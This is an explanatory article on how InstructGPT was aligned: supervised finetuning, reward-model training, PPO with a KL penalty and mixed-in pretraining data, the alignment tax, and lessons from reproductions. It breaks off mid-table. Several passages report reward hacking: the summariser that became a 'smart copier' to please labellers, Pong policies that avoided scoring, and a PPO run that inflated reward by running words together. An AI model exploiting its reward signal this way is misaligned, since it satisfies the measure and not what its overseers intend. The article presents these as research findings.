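# Aligning language models with supervised finetuning, reward models and mixed-in pretraining data

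## What did language models lack before finetuning with human feedback?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. After training on a large body of web pages and books, it can write, translate and answer questions, but the training improves only its predictions of how a document continues. In this field, alignment means changing the program so that it does what its users intend. The best-known method comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that OpenAI had made a family of models called InstructGPT the default in its programming interface in January 2022. OpenAI built them from an existing language model, GPT-3, using human-written examples, human rankings, reinforcement learning and a small share of GPT-3's original training text. Later methods mostly keep, reorder or replace these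 parts.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives this use of the chain rule as the standard way to model text. To write, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

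Training compares these probabilities with real text. Suppose a document contains "the frog sat on the log", and the model gives "log" a probability of 0.2 there. The natural logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.61. The log-likelihood of the text is the sum of these logarithms over every token, and the loss is its negative, usually averaged per token. If the model had given "log" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token would have been 0.69 instead of 1.61. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradients from two objectives can be added together, so a developer can pursue both in one step, and the InstructGPT recipe depends on this.

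Researchers call the first and longest run of such training "pretraining" and the resulting model a "base model". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI tested it without further training by typing in a task, sometimes with a few worked examples. On some tasks, it came close to systems that other groups had finetuned for those tasks.

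Base models were already better than people at predicting the next token, so what GPT-3 lacked as an assistant was not skill at the task it was pretrained on. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on how often their best single guess was right and on the probabilities they gave the true token. Humans did consistently worse than models far smaller than GPT-3.

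### Why a good predictor need not follow an instruction

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes InstructGPT, gives an example in French. The prompt asks for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced three more assignments of the same kind, one of them about a child who ends up inside one of the gods' stories. This is quite sensible as a prediction, since a writing exercise could plausibly appear in a list of similar exercises. The InstructGPT model of the same size began the story, with a lost and exhausted frog looking for a time machine.

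The researchers chose this prompt to show the contrast, though they did not pick among the outputs, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it was. GPT-3 often had the ability to do such tasks, but a plain request did not reliably bring it out. The researchers note that it could do them with more careful prompting. Given another of their prompts, a question about what a list does in a short piece of code, GPT-3 returned four multiple-choice options, but on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time.

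Larger and newer base models behave the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about 2009. A model of the same size that had been trained further after pretraining named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

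Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Supervised finetuning keeps the objective but changes the text, continuing next-token training on good answers that people have written. This helps, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why it falls short of what people want. The loss does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, since both are tokens that differ from the example. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. Finally, the model always continues human text during training but continues its own text in use, so it can drift into situations that the examples never covered.

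### Policy, reward and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning uses a different signal, a reward, which is a number that measures how good a response was. It trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense. The situation is the prompt, the action is the response, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that responses with high scores become more probable. This requires only a judgment of the model's responses, not a correct answer. The judgment also covers the response as a whole, and a low score indicates what to avoid, which an example of good writing does not.

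Asking a person to score every sample would cost far too much, so researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgments and use its scores instead. But the reward model is trained on only certain kinds of text, so it may give bad responses high scores when the policy's output is very different from that text. Researchers usually guard against this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

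Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. To get the divergence, take the logarithm of new probability over old for each response, then average these using the new probabilities as weights:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

A policy that had not moved would have a divergence of zero. If the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the move raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With a penalty of 0.46 times the divergence, the net score is about 0.73, well above the 0.5 for not moving. Moving further, to 0.99 and 0.01, would raise the average reward to 0.99, but the divergence would grow to 0.64 and the net score would fall to 0.70. The best policy under this penalty is therefore about 0.9 and 0.1. With a multiplier of 1, it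 would be roughly 0.73 and 0.27. The multiplier, written as β in papers, determines how much the average reward must rise to justify a given divergence.

### From backflips to summaries

The idea of training a reward model on human comparisons reached modern neural networks through work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model so that the gap between two clips' predicted rewards gave the probability that a person would prefer one to the other, much as a gap in chess ratings gives the probability of a win. They trained a policy on the predicted rewards at the same time. On most of the simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning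 with the true reward. Atari games were harder, and results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

In the same experiments, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy optimized for that part. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. These experiments all took place in small simulated environments and did not involve language.

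Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Labellers, people paid to judge outputs, picked the best of four responses. After training on 5,000 such choices to continue fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, the model produced continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Labellers judged only style, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, as well as to guard against a faulty reward model. They let the policy move 6 to 10 units on the measure that gave 0.37 above. That is much further, but a 24-token passage can vary in far more ways than a choice between two responses.

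The results for summarisation were further from what Ziegler and colleagues intended. With 60,000 labels, the model became what they called a "smart copier". It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news articles. This was partly because copied sentences are usually true, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers also suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. On this account, the training succeeded in satisfying the labellers, but they were not judging what the researchers had in mind, and the paper left that problem open.

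Stiennon and colleagues took up the problem a year later, mostly by managing the labelling better. They trained labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent comparisons in large batches so that they could monitor quality. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The models summarised Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback about 65% of the time.

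That result is good evidence that comparisons can teach something that imitating the available examples had missed, but weaker evidence that comparisons are better than examples in general. The labelling took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the effort spent collecting it. For the larger model alone, reinforcement learning took about 320 days of processor time. As the researchers relaxed the KL penalty, labellers judged the summaries better at first, then worse, even as the reward model's predicted reward kept rising. The work also covered only one task, summarisation.

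In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, defined an aligned assistant for text-based tasks as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that these goals can conflict, for example when a user asks for help with something dangerous. InstructGPT's developers borrowed these criteria for their evaluations. Askell and colleagues mainly studied simple interventions, above all a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 example conversations. They also compared imitation with training models on rankings to score responses. Learning from rankings did much better than imitation on tasks where quality varies by degree, such as summarization, but made little difference where an answer either passes or fails. They did not train a policy against those scores, but Anthropic did in *Training a Helpful and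 Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which appeared shortly after the InstructGPT paper.

### The alignment tax

Askell and colleagues also asked whether alignment makes a model worse at other things, and they called such a loss a "tax". Christiano (2020) had already used the term in a talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, for any extra burden of insisting on aligned systems. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* later split this into lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before release. In work on finetuning, "alignment tax" usually means the first of these, the ability that a model loses on other tasks as a result of being aligned, and the term has that meaning from here on.

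Askell and colleagues found that prompting alone did little harm to performance. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a word-prediction test. But a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, and they warned that more intensive methods might do more harm.

The tax is a net figure, so it can hide how many test items a model gained and lost. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions, item by item, on tests of linguistic ability in many languages. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 lost 14.5% of the items after further training and gained 2.9%, a tax of 11.6 percentage points. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families. Further training now includes much besides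 human feedback, so these numbers do not show that alignment in particular caused the losses. Some researchers also count drawbacks that accuracy scores don't measure, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists poorer calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and less varied output among them.

OpenAI worried that if an aligned model was worse at something developers needed, they would have a reason to use the unaligned one. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high alignment tax, meaning a large loss of performance, might never be adopted. Finetuning took less than 2% of the computing that pretraining had, so the expense of development was not the obstacle. The tax was perhaps not a pressing problem for OpenAI's own customers in 2022, because the losses showed up on academic tests such as reading comprehension and translation,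 whereas about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues were thinking of highly capable future systems, which someone might leave unaligned because the tax was too high. EA Forum's *alignment tax* credits Christiano with two ways to deal with the tax, which are to persuade people to accept it or to reduce it. OpenAI tried to reduce it by training on some of GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning.

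## How does the original recipe work, step by step?

OpenAI's procedure has three training stages: supervised finetuning of GPT-3, training a reward model on people's rankings, and reinforcement learning using that model's scores. OpenAI mixed a small amount of GPT-3's pretraining text into the supervised finetuning and a much larger amount into the reinforcement learning. It applied the procedure to models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

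### Prompts and labellers

The training prompts had to resemble real requests, but at first OpenAI had few real requests to work from. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it did not reliably follow them. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were an instruction followed by several worked examples, and some imitated uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI finetuned an early model using these prompts and released it for testing in early 2021. It could then collect prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they wrote.

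Ouyang and colleagues dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. They also put all of each user's prompts in either the training, validation or test set, so no test prompts came from users in the training set.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label the data, and used a screening test to choose them. The test measured how often candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and how well they answered delicate prompts themselves. The chosen labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Their instructions for producing training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations, so the reward model learned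 a somewhat different standard from the one OpenAI later used to judge the results.

| Stage | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

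The prompts come increasingly from customers rather than labellers as the stages proceed. The 11,295 labeller prompts contain fewer separate ideas than that, because the researchers turned one instruction with several worked examples into several prompts by varying which examples appeared. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers'. About 96% of the data was in English.

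### Two supervised models

OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 on the labellers' responses separately for two purposes, and the resulting models are easy to confuse because the paper calls both "SFT".

OpenAI compared its final models against baseline models trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations, without any pretraining text. Each training step used 32 examples, or 8 for the largest model. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, peaked at 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the two smaller models and 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, and fell to a tenth of its peak by the end. The researchers also applied dropout of 0.2, which randomly switches off a fifth of certain internal signals at each step to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them.

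After the first epoch, the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse, which usually means a model has begun to memorise its examples. Ouyang and colleagues kept training because the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings were still improving. The loss measures how well the model predicts one labeller's exact wording, and a model can get worse at that while its own answers get better. The researchers chose the final version of the baseline by its reward model score, so in practice the stages overlapped.

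The other supervised model is the starting point for reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained it for only 2 epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and chose its learning rate for a low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. The researchers also tried one epoch, and mixes with no pretraining data or with 50%. The 10% mix stood out in labellers' ratings of the final policies, although the researchers thought the exact choice mattered little.

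A frozen copy of this two-epoch model is also the reference for the KL penalty. A reimplementation that started reinforcement learning from the 16-epoch baseline would change both the policy's starting point and the model that the penalty keeps it close to.

### Training the reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The original layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and OpenAI replaced it with one that outputs a single number. The network takes the prompt and response together as input, and that number is its score.

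OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have required far more compute during reinforcement learning. Sharing one reward model also made the policies easier to compare. According to the paper's appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model finetuned on public datasets, mostly of question answering and reasoning, although the main text describes it as starting from a supervised model. This choice was "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from plain GPT-3 or from a supervised model gave similar results.

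For each prompt, a labeller saw 4 to 9 responses. Most came from supervised models and some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The labeller rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it attempted the right task, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. A ranking of 4 responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36. The researchers discarded tied pairs and trained on the rest.

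Write r_w for the score of the response that the labeller preferred and r_l for the score of the other. The model's probability that the labeller would prefer the first is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the labeller had preferred the lower-scoring response, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient would also have been slightly more than twice as large, so training corrects the reward model most strongly where it ranked a pair wrongly.

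The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. After training, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. A response with a score of 1.5 is therefore 1.5 above the reward model's average score for the demonstrations.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because each response in a ranking of 9 appears in up to 8 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the model trained on the same response in many updates and overfitted within a single epoch. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element and averaging their losses, so that the model learns from each response in only one update. This also reduces computation, because the network scores each of the 9 responses only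 once to obtain all 36 differences. Averaging the losses also stops a prompt with 9 responses from counting six times as much as one with 4.

Each batch held 64 prompts, which gave up to 2,304 pairs. OpenAI trained for one epoch at a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly led to overfitting.

### The objective for reinforcement learning

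In the third stage, an episode consists of one customer prompt, one response from the policy and one score from the reward model. Nobody labels anything. The policy's parameters change so as to increase

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]

E stands for an average. In the first average, x is a prompt, y is a response written by the current policy, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. π_RL(y|x) is the policy's probability of writing y given x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen two-epoch model. In the second average, x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. This part is GPT-3's original pretraining objective and involves no prompt, response or reward.

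OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. It called the models trained with γ set to zero "PPO" and those trained with the full objective "PPO-ptx". "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

The first average combines a score with a charge for moving away from the reference. Take a response with a score of 1.5 and a log ratio of 20. Its penalised reward is

1.5 − 0.02 × 20 = 1.1

A log ratio of 20 means that the policy is about 485 million times as likely as the reference to write this response. A response of 100 tokens reaches that ratio if the policy makes each token about 22% more probable. Suppose another response to the same prompt has a score of 1.3 and a log ratio of 2. Its penalised reward is 1.26, so it ranks above the first response under the objective despite its lower score.

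The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence. In code, the penalty applies to each token, since the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The reward model's score is added only at the last token. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can judge. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) say in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that it also discourages the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering.

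### Turning a score into an update

The pretraining part of the objective is easy to optimise because the program can compute its gradient directly. The reward part is harder because the score depends on which tokens the policy sampled, and a program cannot take a derivative through a random draw. Policy gradient methods get around this by adjusting the log-probability of each sampled token up or down in proportion to how well the response turned out.

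A raw score is a poor measure of whether a response is better than usual for its prompt. On an easy prompt, nearly every response might score 1.5, so that score is no reason to make any of them more probable. The recipe therefore trains another network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from the prompt and the response so far. The advantage is the difference between the actual outcome and the value function's prediction. Training makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

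OpenAI's value function had 6 billion parameters at every policy size and started as a copy of the reward model. Because the score comes only at the end of a response, the value function's predictions are used to divide credit among the tokens. The method, generalised advantage estimation, first calculates a prediction error at each token, which is the reward received there plus the new prediction minus the previous one. Each token's advantage is its own error plus a share of the later errors that shrinks with distance, at a rate set by a number λ between 0 and 1.

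For a three-token response, ignoring the KL penalty, the value function might predict 0.5 before the first token, 0.9 after it and 0.6 after the second. The third token ends the response, and the final score is 1.0. The surprises are then 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4. With λ at 0, these are the advantages, and they depend entirely on predictions that may be wrong. With λ at 1, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that token, which gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. These rely less on the value function but are fully exposed to the randomness of the tokens sampled later. At 0.95, a common setting, the advantages are about 0.48, 0.08 and 0.40. The second token looked like a mistake when the policy sampled it, but the response recovered, so training barely changes that token's probability.

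Generating responses is slow, so it would be wasteful to discard a batch after one small update. OpenAI generated 512 responses at a time from the policy, split them into 8 minibatches of 64, and updated the policy after each minibatch. By the second minibatch, however, the policy differs slightly from the version that generated the responses.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, deals with this by using the ratio ρ of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the response. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token's original probability was 0.30, raising it improves the objective only up to 0.36 when the advantage is positive, and lowering it improves the objective only down to 0.24 when the advantage is negative. Clipping doesn't stop the gradient from correcting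 changes in the wrong direction, so if a token with a negative advantage has become more probable than 0.36, the gradient still pushes its probability back down.

OpenAI went through each batch only once. In a single pass, clipping has no effect on the first minibatch, because every ratio is exactly 1, and it would never have any if the batch were not split into minibatches. But Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF that the policy has already changed by the time it reaches the later minibatches, so clipping can take effect there.

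Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the policy changes, but over different periods. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, a few updates earlier. Over about 500 batches, the small changes it permits can add up to a large one. The KL penalty measures the policy's total distance from the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

### Adding the pretraining gradient

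For each minibatch, the program computes the PPO gradient on 64 responses. It then computes the gradient of the log-likelihood on pretraining passages, multiplies that by 27.8 and adds it to the first. Only then does it change the policy, in one step. The policy never takes a step for reward alone followed by another to repair the damage. In outline, the whole third stage looks like this:

```
policy    = supervised model (2 epochs, 10% pretraining data)
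reference = frozen copy of policy
value     = copy of reward model

repeat about 500 times:
    draw 512 customer prompts
    policy writes one response to each
    for each response:
        reward at every token = -0.02 * (log policy - log reference)
        add the reward model's score at the last token
        compute advantages from the rewards and value predictions
    split the responses into 8 minibatches of 64
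    for each minibatch:
        g_rl  = gradient of the clipped PPO objective
        g_pre = gradient of log-likelihood on 512 pretraining passages
        step the policy along g_rl + 27.8 * g_pre
        step the value function towards the rewards that followed
```

Training ran for 256,000 episodes and about 4,000 updates. Each of the roughly 31,000 prompts came up about eight times, each time with a new response. For each episode, OpenAI also drew eight pretraining examples at random from GPT-3's original training data, or about two million in total. It sampled responses at a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, and gave later rewards the same weight as earlier ones. The learning rate rose over the first 10 batches and then stayed constant. OpenAI also kept a moving average of the policy's parameters to smooth out the noise of individual updates.

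The value γ = 27.8 depends on the units of the two gradients it balances, so it doesn't mean that pretraining counted almost 28 times as much as human feedback. One gradient comes from reward scores and the other from the log-probability of text. If OpenAI had trained a reward model with scores ten times as large, and scaled β to match, the same balance would have required a γ ten times as large. Averaging the log-likelihood over the tokens of a passage instead of summing it would change the required γ by a factor of hundreds or more.

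The gradients also differ in size before any multiplication. GPT-3 had already trained at length on this kind of text, and the 10% mix had kept the starting model close to GPT-3, so there was little left to improve on average and the pretraining gradient was probably small. In an invented model with two parameters, the PPO gradient might be (3, −1) and the pretraining gradient (−0.02, 0.05). Multiplying the pretraining gradient by 27.8 gives about (−0.56, 1.39), and the sum is (2.44, 0.39). The first parameter moves slightly less than it would under PPO alone, while the second reverses direction because its multiplied pretraining gradient is larger than its PPO gradient. With γ at 1, the sum would have been (2.98, −0.95), almost the same as the PPO gradient alone.

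Adam, the optimiser OpenAI used, makes the absolute sizes of the two gradients matter even less. It divides the step for each parameter by a running measure of how large that parameter's recent gradients have been. Doubling both gradients would leave the steps almost unchanged, so their relative size is what matters. The open training library *OpenRLHF* (2024) also treats the coefficient as relative, tuning the pretraining term to the scale of the policy loss. OpenAI found its coefficient, 27.8, by experiment, and someone who copied it into a program with different reward scores or averaging would have no reason to expect the same balance.

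Using eight pretraining examples per episode makes the average pretraining gradient less noisy without multiplying it further. Ouyang and colleagues held γ constant when they varied this ratio. With four examples per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. In preliminary runs with 32, labellers gave the models better ratings, but training took several times as long. They compromised on eight, which still doubled the training time compared with leaving out the pretraining data.

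Mixing in pretraining data also seems to have made training more stable. In a search over learning rates for the two smaller models, every run without pretraining data diverged when the rate exceeded 8.05 × 10⁻⁶. Runs with pretraining data were less sensitive to the learning rate.

### What reproductions found to matter

This outline leaves out many small decisions, some of which determine whether training works. The best public evidence comes from two attempts to rebuild OpenAI's earlier systems. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the 2019 work on text style, with learning curves that nearly matched those from OpenAI's original code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, using open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It focused on summaries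 because they are quicker to produce and easier to judge than answers to general instructions. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Neither project mixed in pretraining data, so both support the reward model and PPO steps but do not test the combined objective.

Several of the details concern how a response ends. A language model ends a response by producing a special end-of-text token. Training programs also pad short examples so that all the examples in a batch have the same length, and a common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token as padding. Training ignores padding, so with this shortcut it also ignores the real end-of-text tokens, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

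The reward model also depends on the end-of-text token. Its training loss applied only to the score at that token, so scores at earlier positions are meaningless. In one summary that Huang and colleagues printed, the final score was 0.65, while earlier scores went as low as −7. A program that reads the wrong position would still run, but it would train the policy on noise. A response without an end-of-text token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed reward of −1. They believe OpenAI did the same in its summarisation work, and the 2019 code does something similar. The zero point of the scores therefore matters, because a reward of −1 is a punishment only if ordinary responses score above it. Both projects shifted the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning began.

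PPO also needs the program to compute token probabilities the same way each time. Dropout prevents this because it switches off different signals on each run. The same policy then gives the same response two different probabilities, and the ratio ρ differs from 1 before any update. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off in all three stages. Sampling temperature can cause a similar mismatch. A temperature below 1 makes the policy favour its most likely tokens, and the program has to apply the same adjustment when it later computes their probabilities. In an informal test without the adjustment, Hugging Face found that the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell. InstructGPT avoided this problem by sampling at a temperature of 1, which needs no adjustment.

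The value function needs a good initialization, since bad predictions produce bad advantages in the first updates. OpenAI initialized it from the reward model, as did Huang and colleagues. *OpenRLHF* also freezes the policy at first while the value function learns, and gives the value function a higher learning rate than the policy.

Implementations also commonly normalise the advantages within each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps a batch of unusually high or low rewards from causing an outsized update. It also fixes the scale of the PPO gradient, so a program that normalises advantages will need a different γ from one that does not. It is less clear that normalising the rewards themselves helps. When Huang and colleagues did so, the summaries became shorter and the judge chose them less often, though the difference in preference largely disappeared when the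 summaries compared were of similar length.

With some of the worst errors, training proceeds normally but the model learns the wrong thing. Lambert lists several. The program might train on padding or include the prompt's tokens, which the policy did not choose, in the policy loss. It might also reuse the probabilities stored when the policy wrote the responses instead of computing the current ones, which keeps the ratio near 1, so nothing is clipped. He suggests watching the share of tokens that PPO clips. A share of zero suggests that the clipping is not working, and one above half means that the policy is changing too fast.

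A rising reward doesn't prove that training is working. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model achieved higher penalised rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces. The KL divergence in these runs had reached about 50 and 85, high enough to reveal the problem. In experiments with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues also found that the KL divergence, the length of responses and the policy's uncertainty about its next token were better indicators of stability than the reward or the loss. They concluded that the key to making PPO work is limiting how far the policy can move.

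The recipe is demanding to run because it keeps four networks in use at once: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value function. Lambert estimates that four networks of 7 billion parameters each take up about 56 gigabytes, before counting the extra memory needed for training. OpenAI saved a good deal of memory by using a small reward model. At the largest size, the policy and reference had 175 billion parameters each, while the reward model and value function together added only 12 billion.

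Most of the time in a PPO step goes into generating responses, since the policy produces them one token at a time. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model with a value function of the same size. In one configuration, a full step took 54 seconds, including 36 for generating responses and fewer than 9 for the updates. That run didn't mix in pretraining data, which would make the updates longer but wouldn't affect generation time.

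Open versions of the recipe have treated the pretraining term as optional. The toolkit *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), which follows InstructGPT's three stages closely, lets developers switch it on. Developers who use it still need suitable text, and the companies that release models often keep their pretraining data private. *Safe RLHF* (2023) ran into this problem, so it kept the form of OpenAI's objective, with γ multiplying a next-token term, but computed that term on the instructions and responses from its supervised finetuning.

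## What did each stage change in the original experiment?

In 2022 OpenAI compared four kinds of model at each of three sizes: plain GPT-3, the supervised baseline (SFT), PPO, and PPO-ptx, which is InstructGPT. The SFT baseline was finetuned for 16 epochs, but both kinds of PPO model started from a separate model finetuned for two. The difference between an SFT score and a PPO score is therefore only a rough measure of what reinforcement learning did, though most of the results still make sense if each model is treated as one stage further along than the last.

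### Which answers labellers preferred

OpenAI's main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. GPT-3 did worst. It improved when a few examples of instruction-following were added before each prompt, supervised finetuning improved on that, and PPO did better still. In direct comparisons at the largest size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 percentage points), and to those of GPT-3 with the added examples 71% of the time (±4 points).

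The 71% figure is the fairer measure of what training added, because much of GPT-3's poor performance came from plain requests failing to bring out abilities it already had. Two of the researchers competed to find the best examples to add, spending an hour each, and they kept the set that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. A longer search might have found examples that improved GPT-3's results further.

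Labellers also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the SFT baseline's about 73% of the time, so the later stages improved considerably on demonstrations alone. But those stages used additional human work, in the form of rankings, and the comparison doesn't show how much the same effort spent on more demonstrations would have helped. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries has the same limitation. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to labellers' preferences.

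Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and this result drew the most attention. The smaller model was better at doing what customers asked, and most of them asked for writing and ideas, but it was not more capable. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it got 56% of the questions right when given worked examples, against 79% for the large GPT-3.

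Ouyang and colleagues tested for two possible biases towards their models in the preference results. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, who had reason to write plain instructions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. The labellers who judged the responses had also produced the training data, so OpenAI hired a separate group who had produced none of it. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned the tastes of the original 40 labellers, although both groups came from the same two contracting firms.

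OpenAI also finetuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The two models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT baseline, even though the baseline had trained on far fewer examples. For these customers, how closely the demonstrations resembled their requests mattered more than how many there were.

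Labellers also answered specific questions about each response. According to OpenAI's announcement, they judged 81% of GPT-3's responses appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88% for the SFT models and 90% for InstructGPT, averaged over model sizes. On this measure, most of the improvement came from supervised finetuning. InstructGPT was also better than GPT-3 at attempting the right task and following explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit.

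### What the models lost on academic tests

The alignment tax appeared on standard academic tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, and higher is better. The prompts included worked examples in the first four rows but not in the last.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
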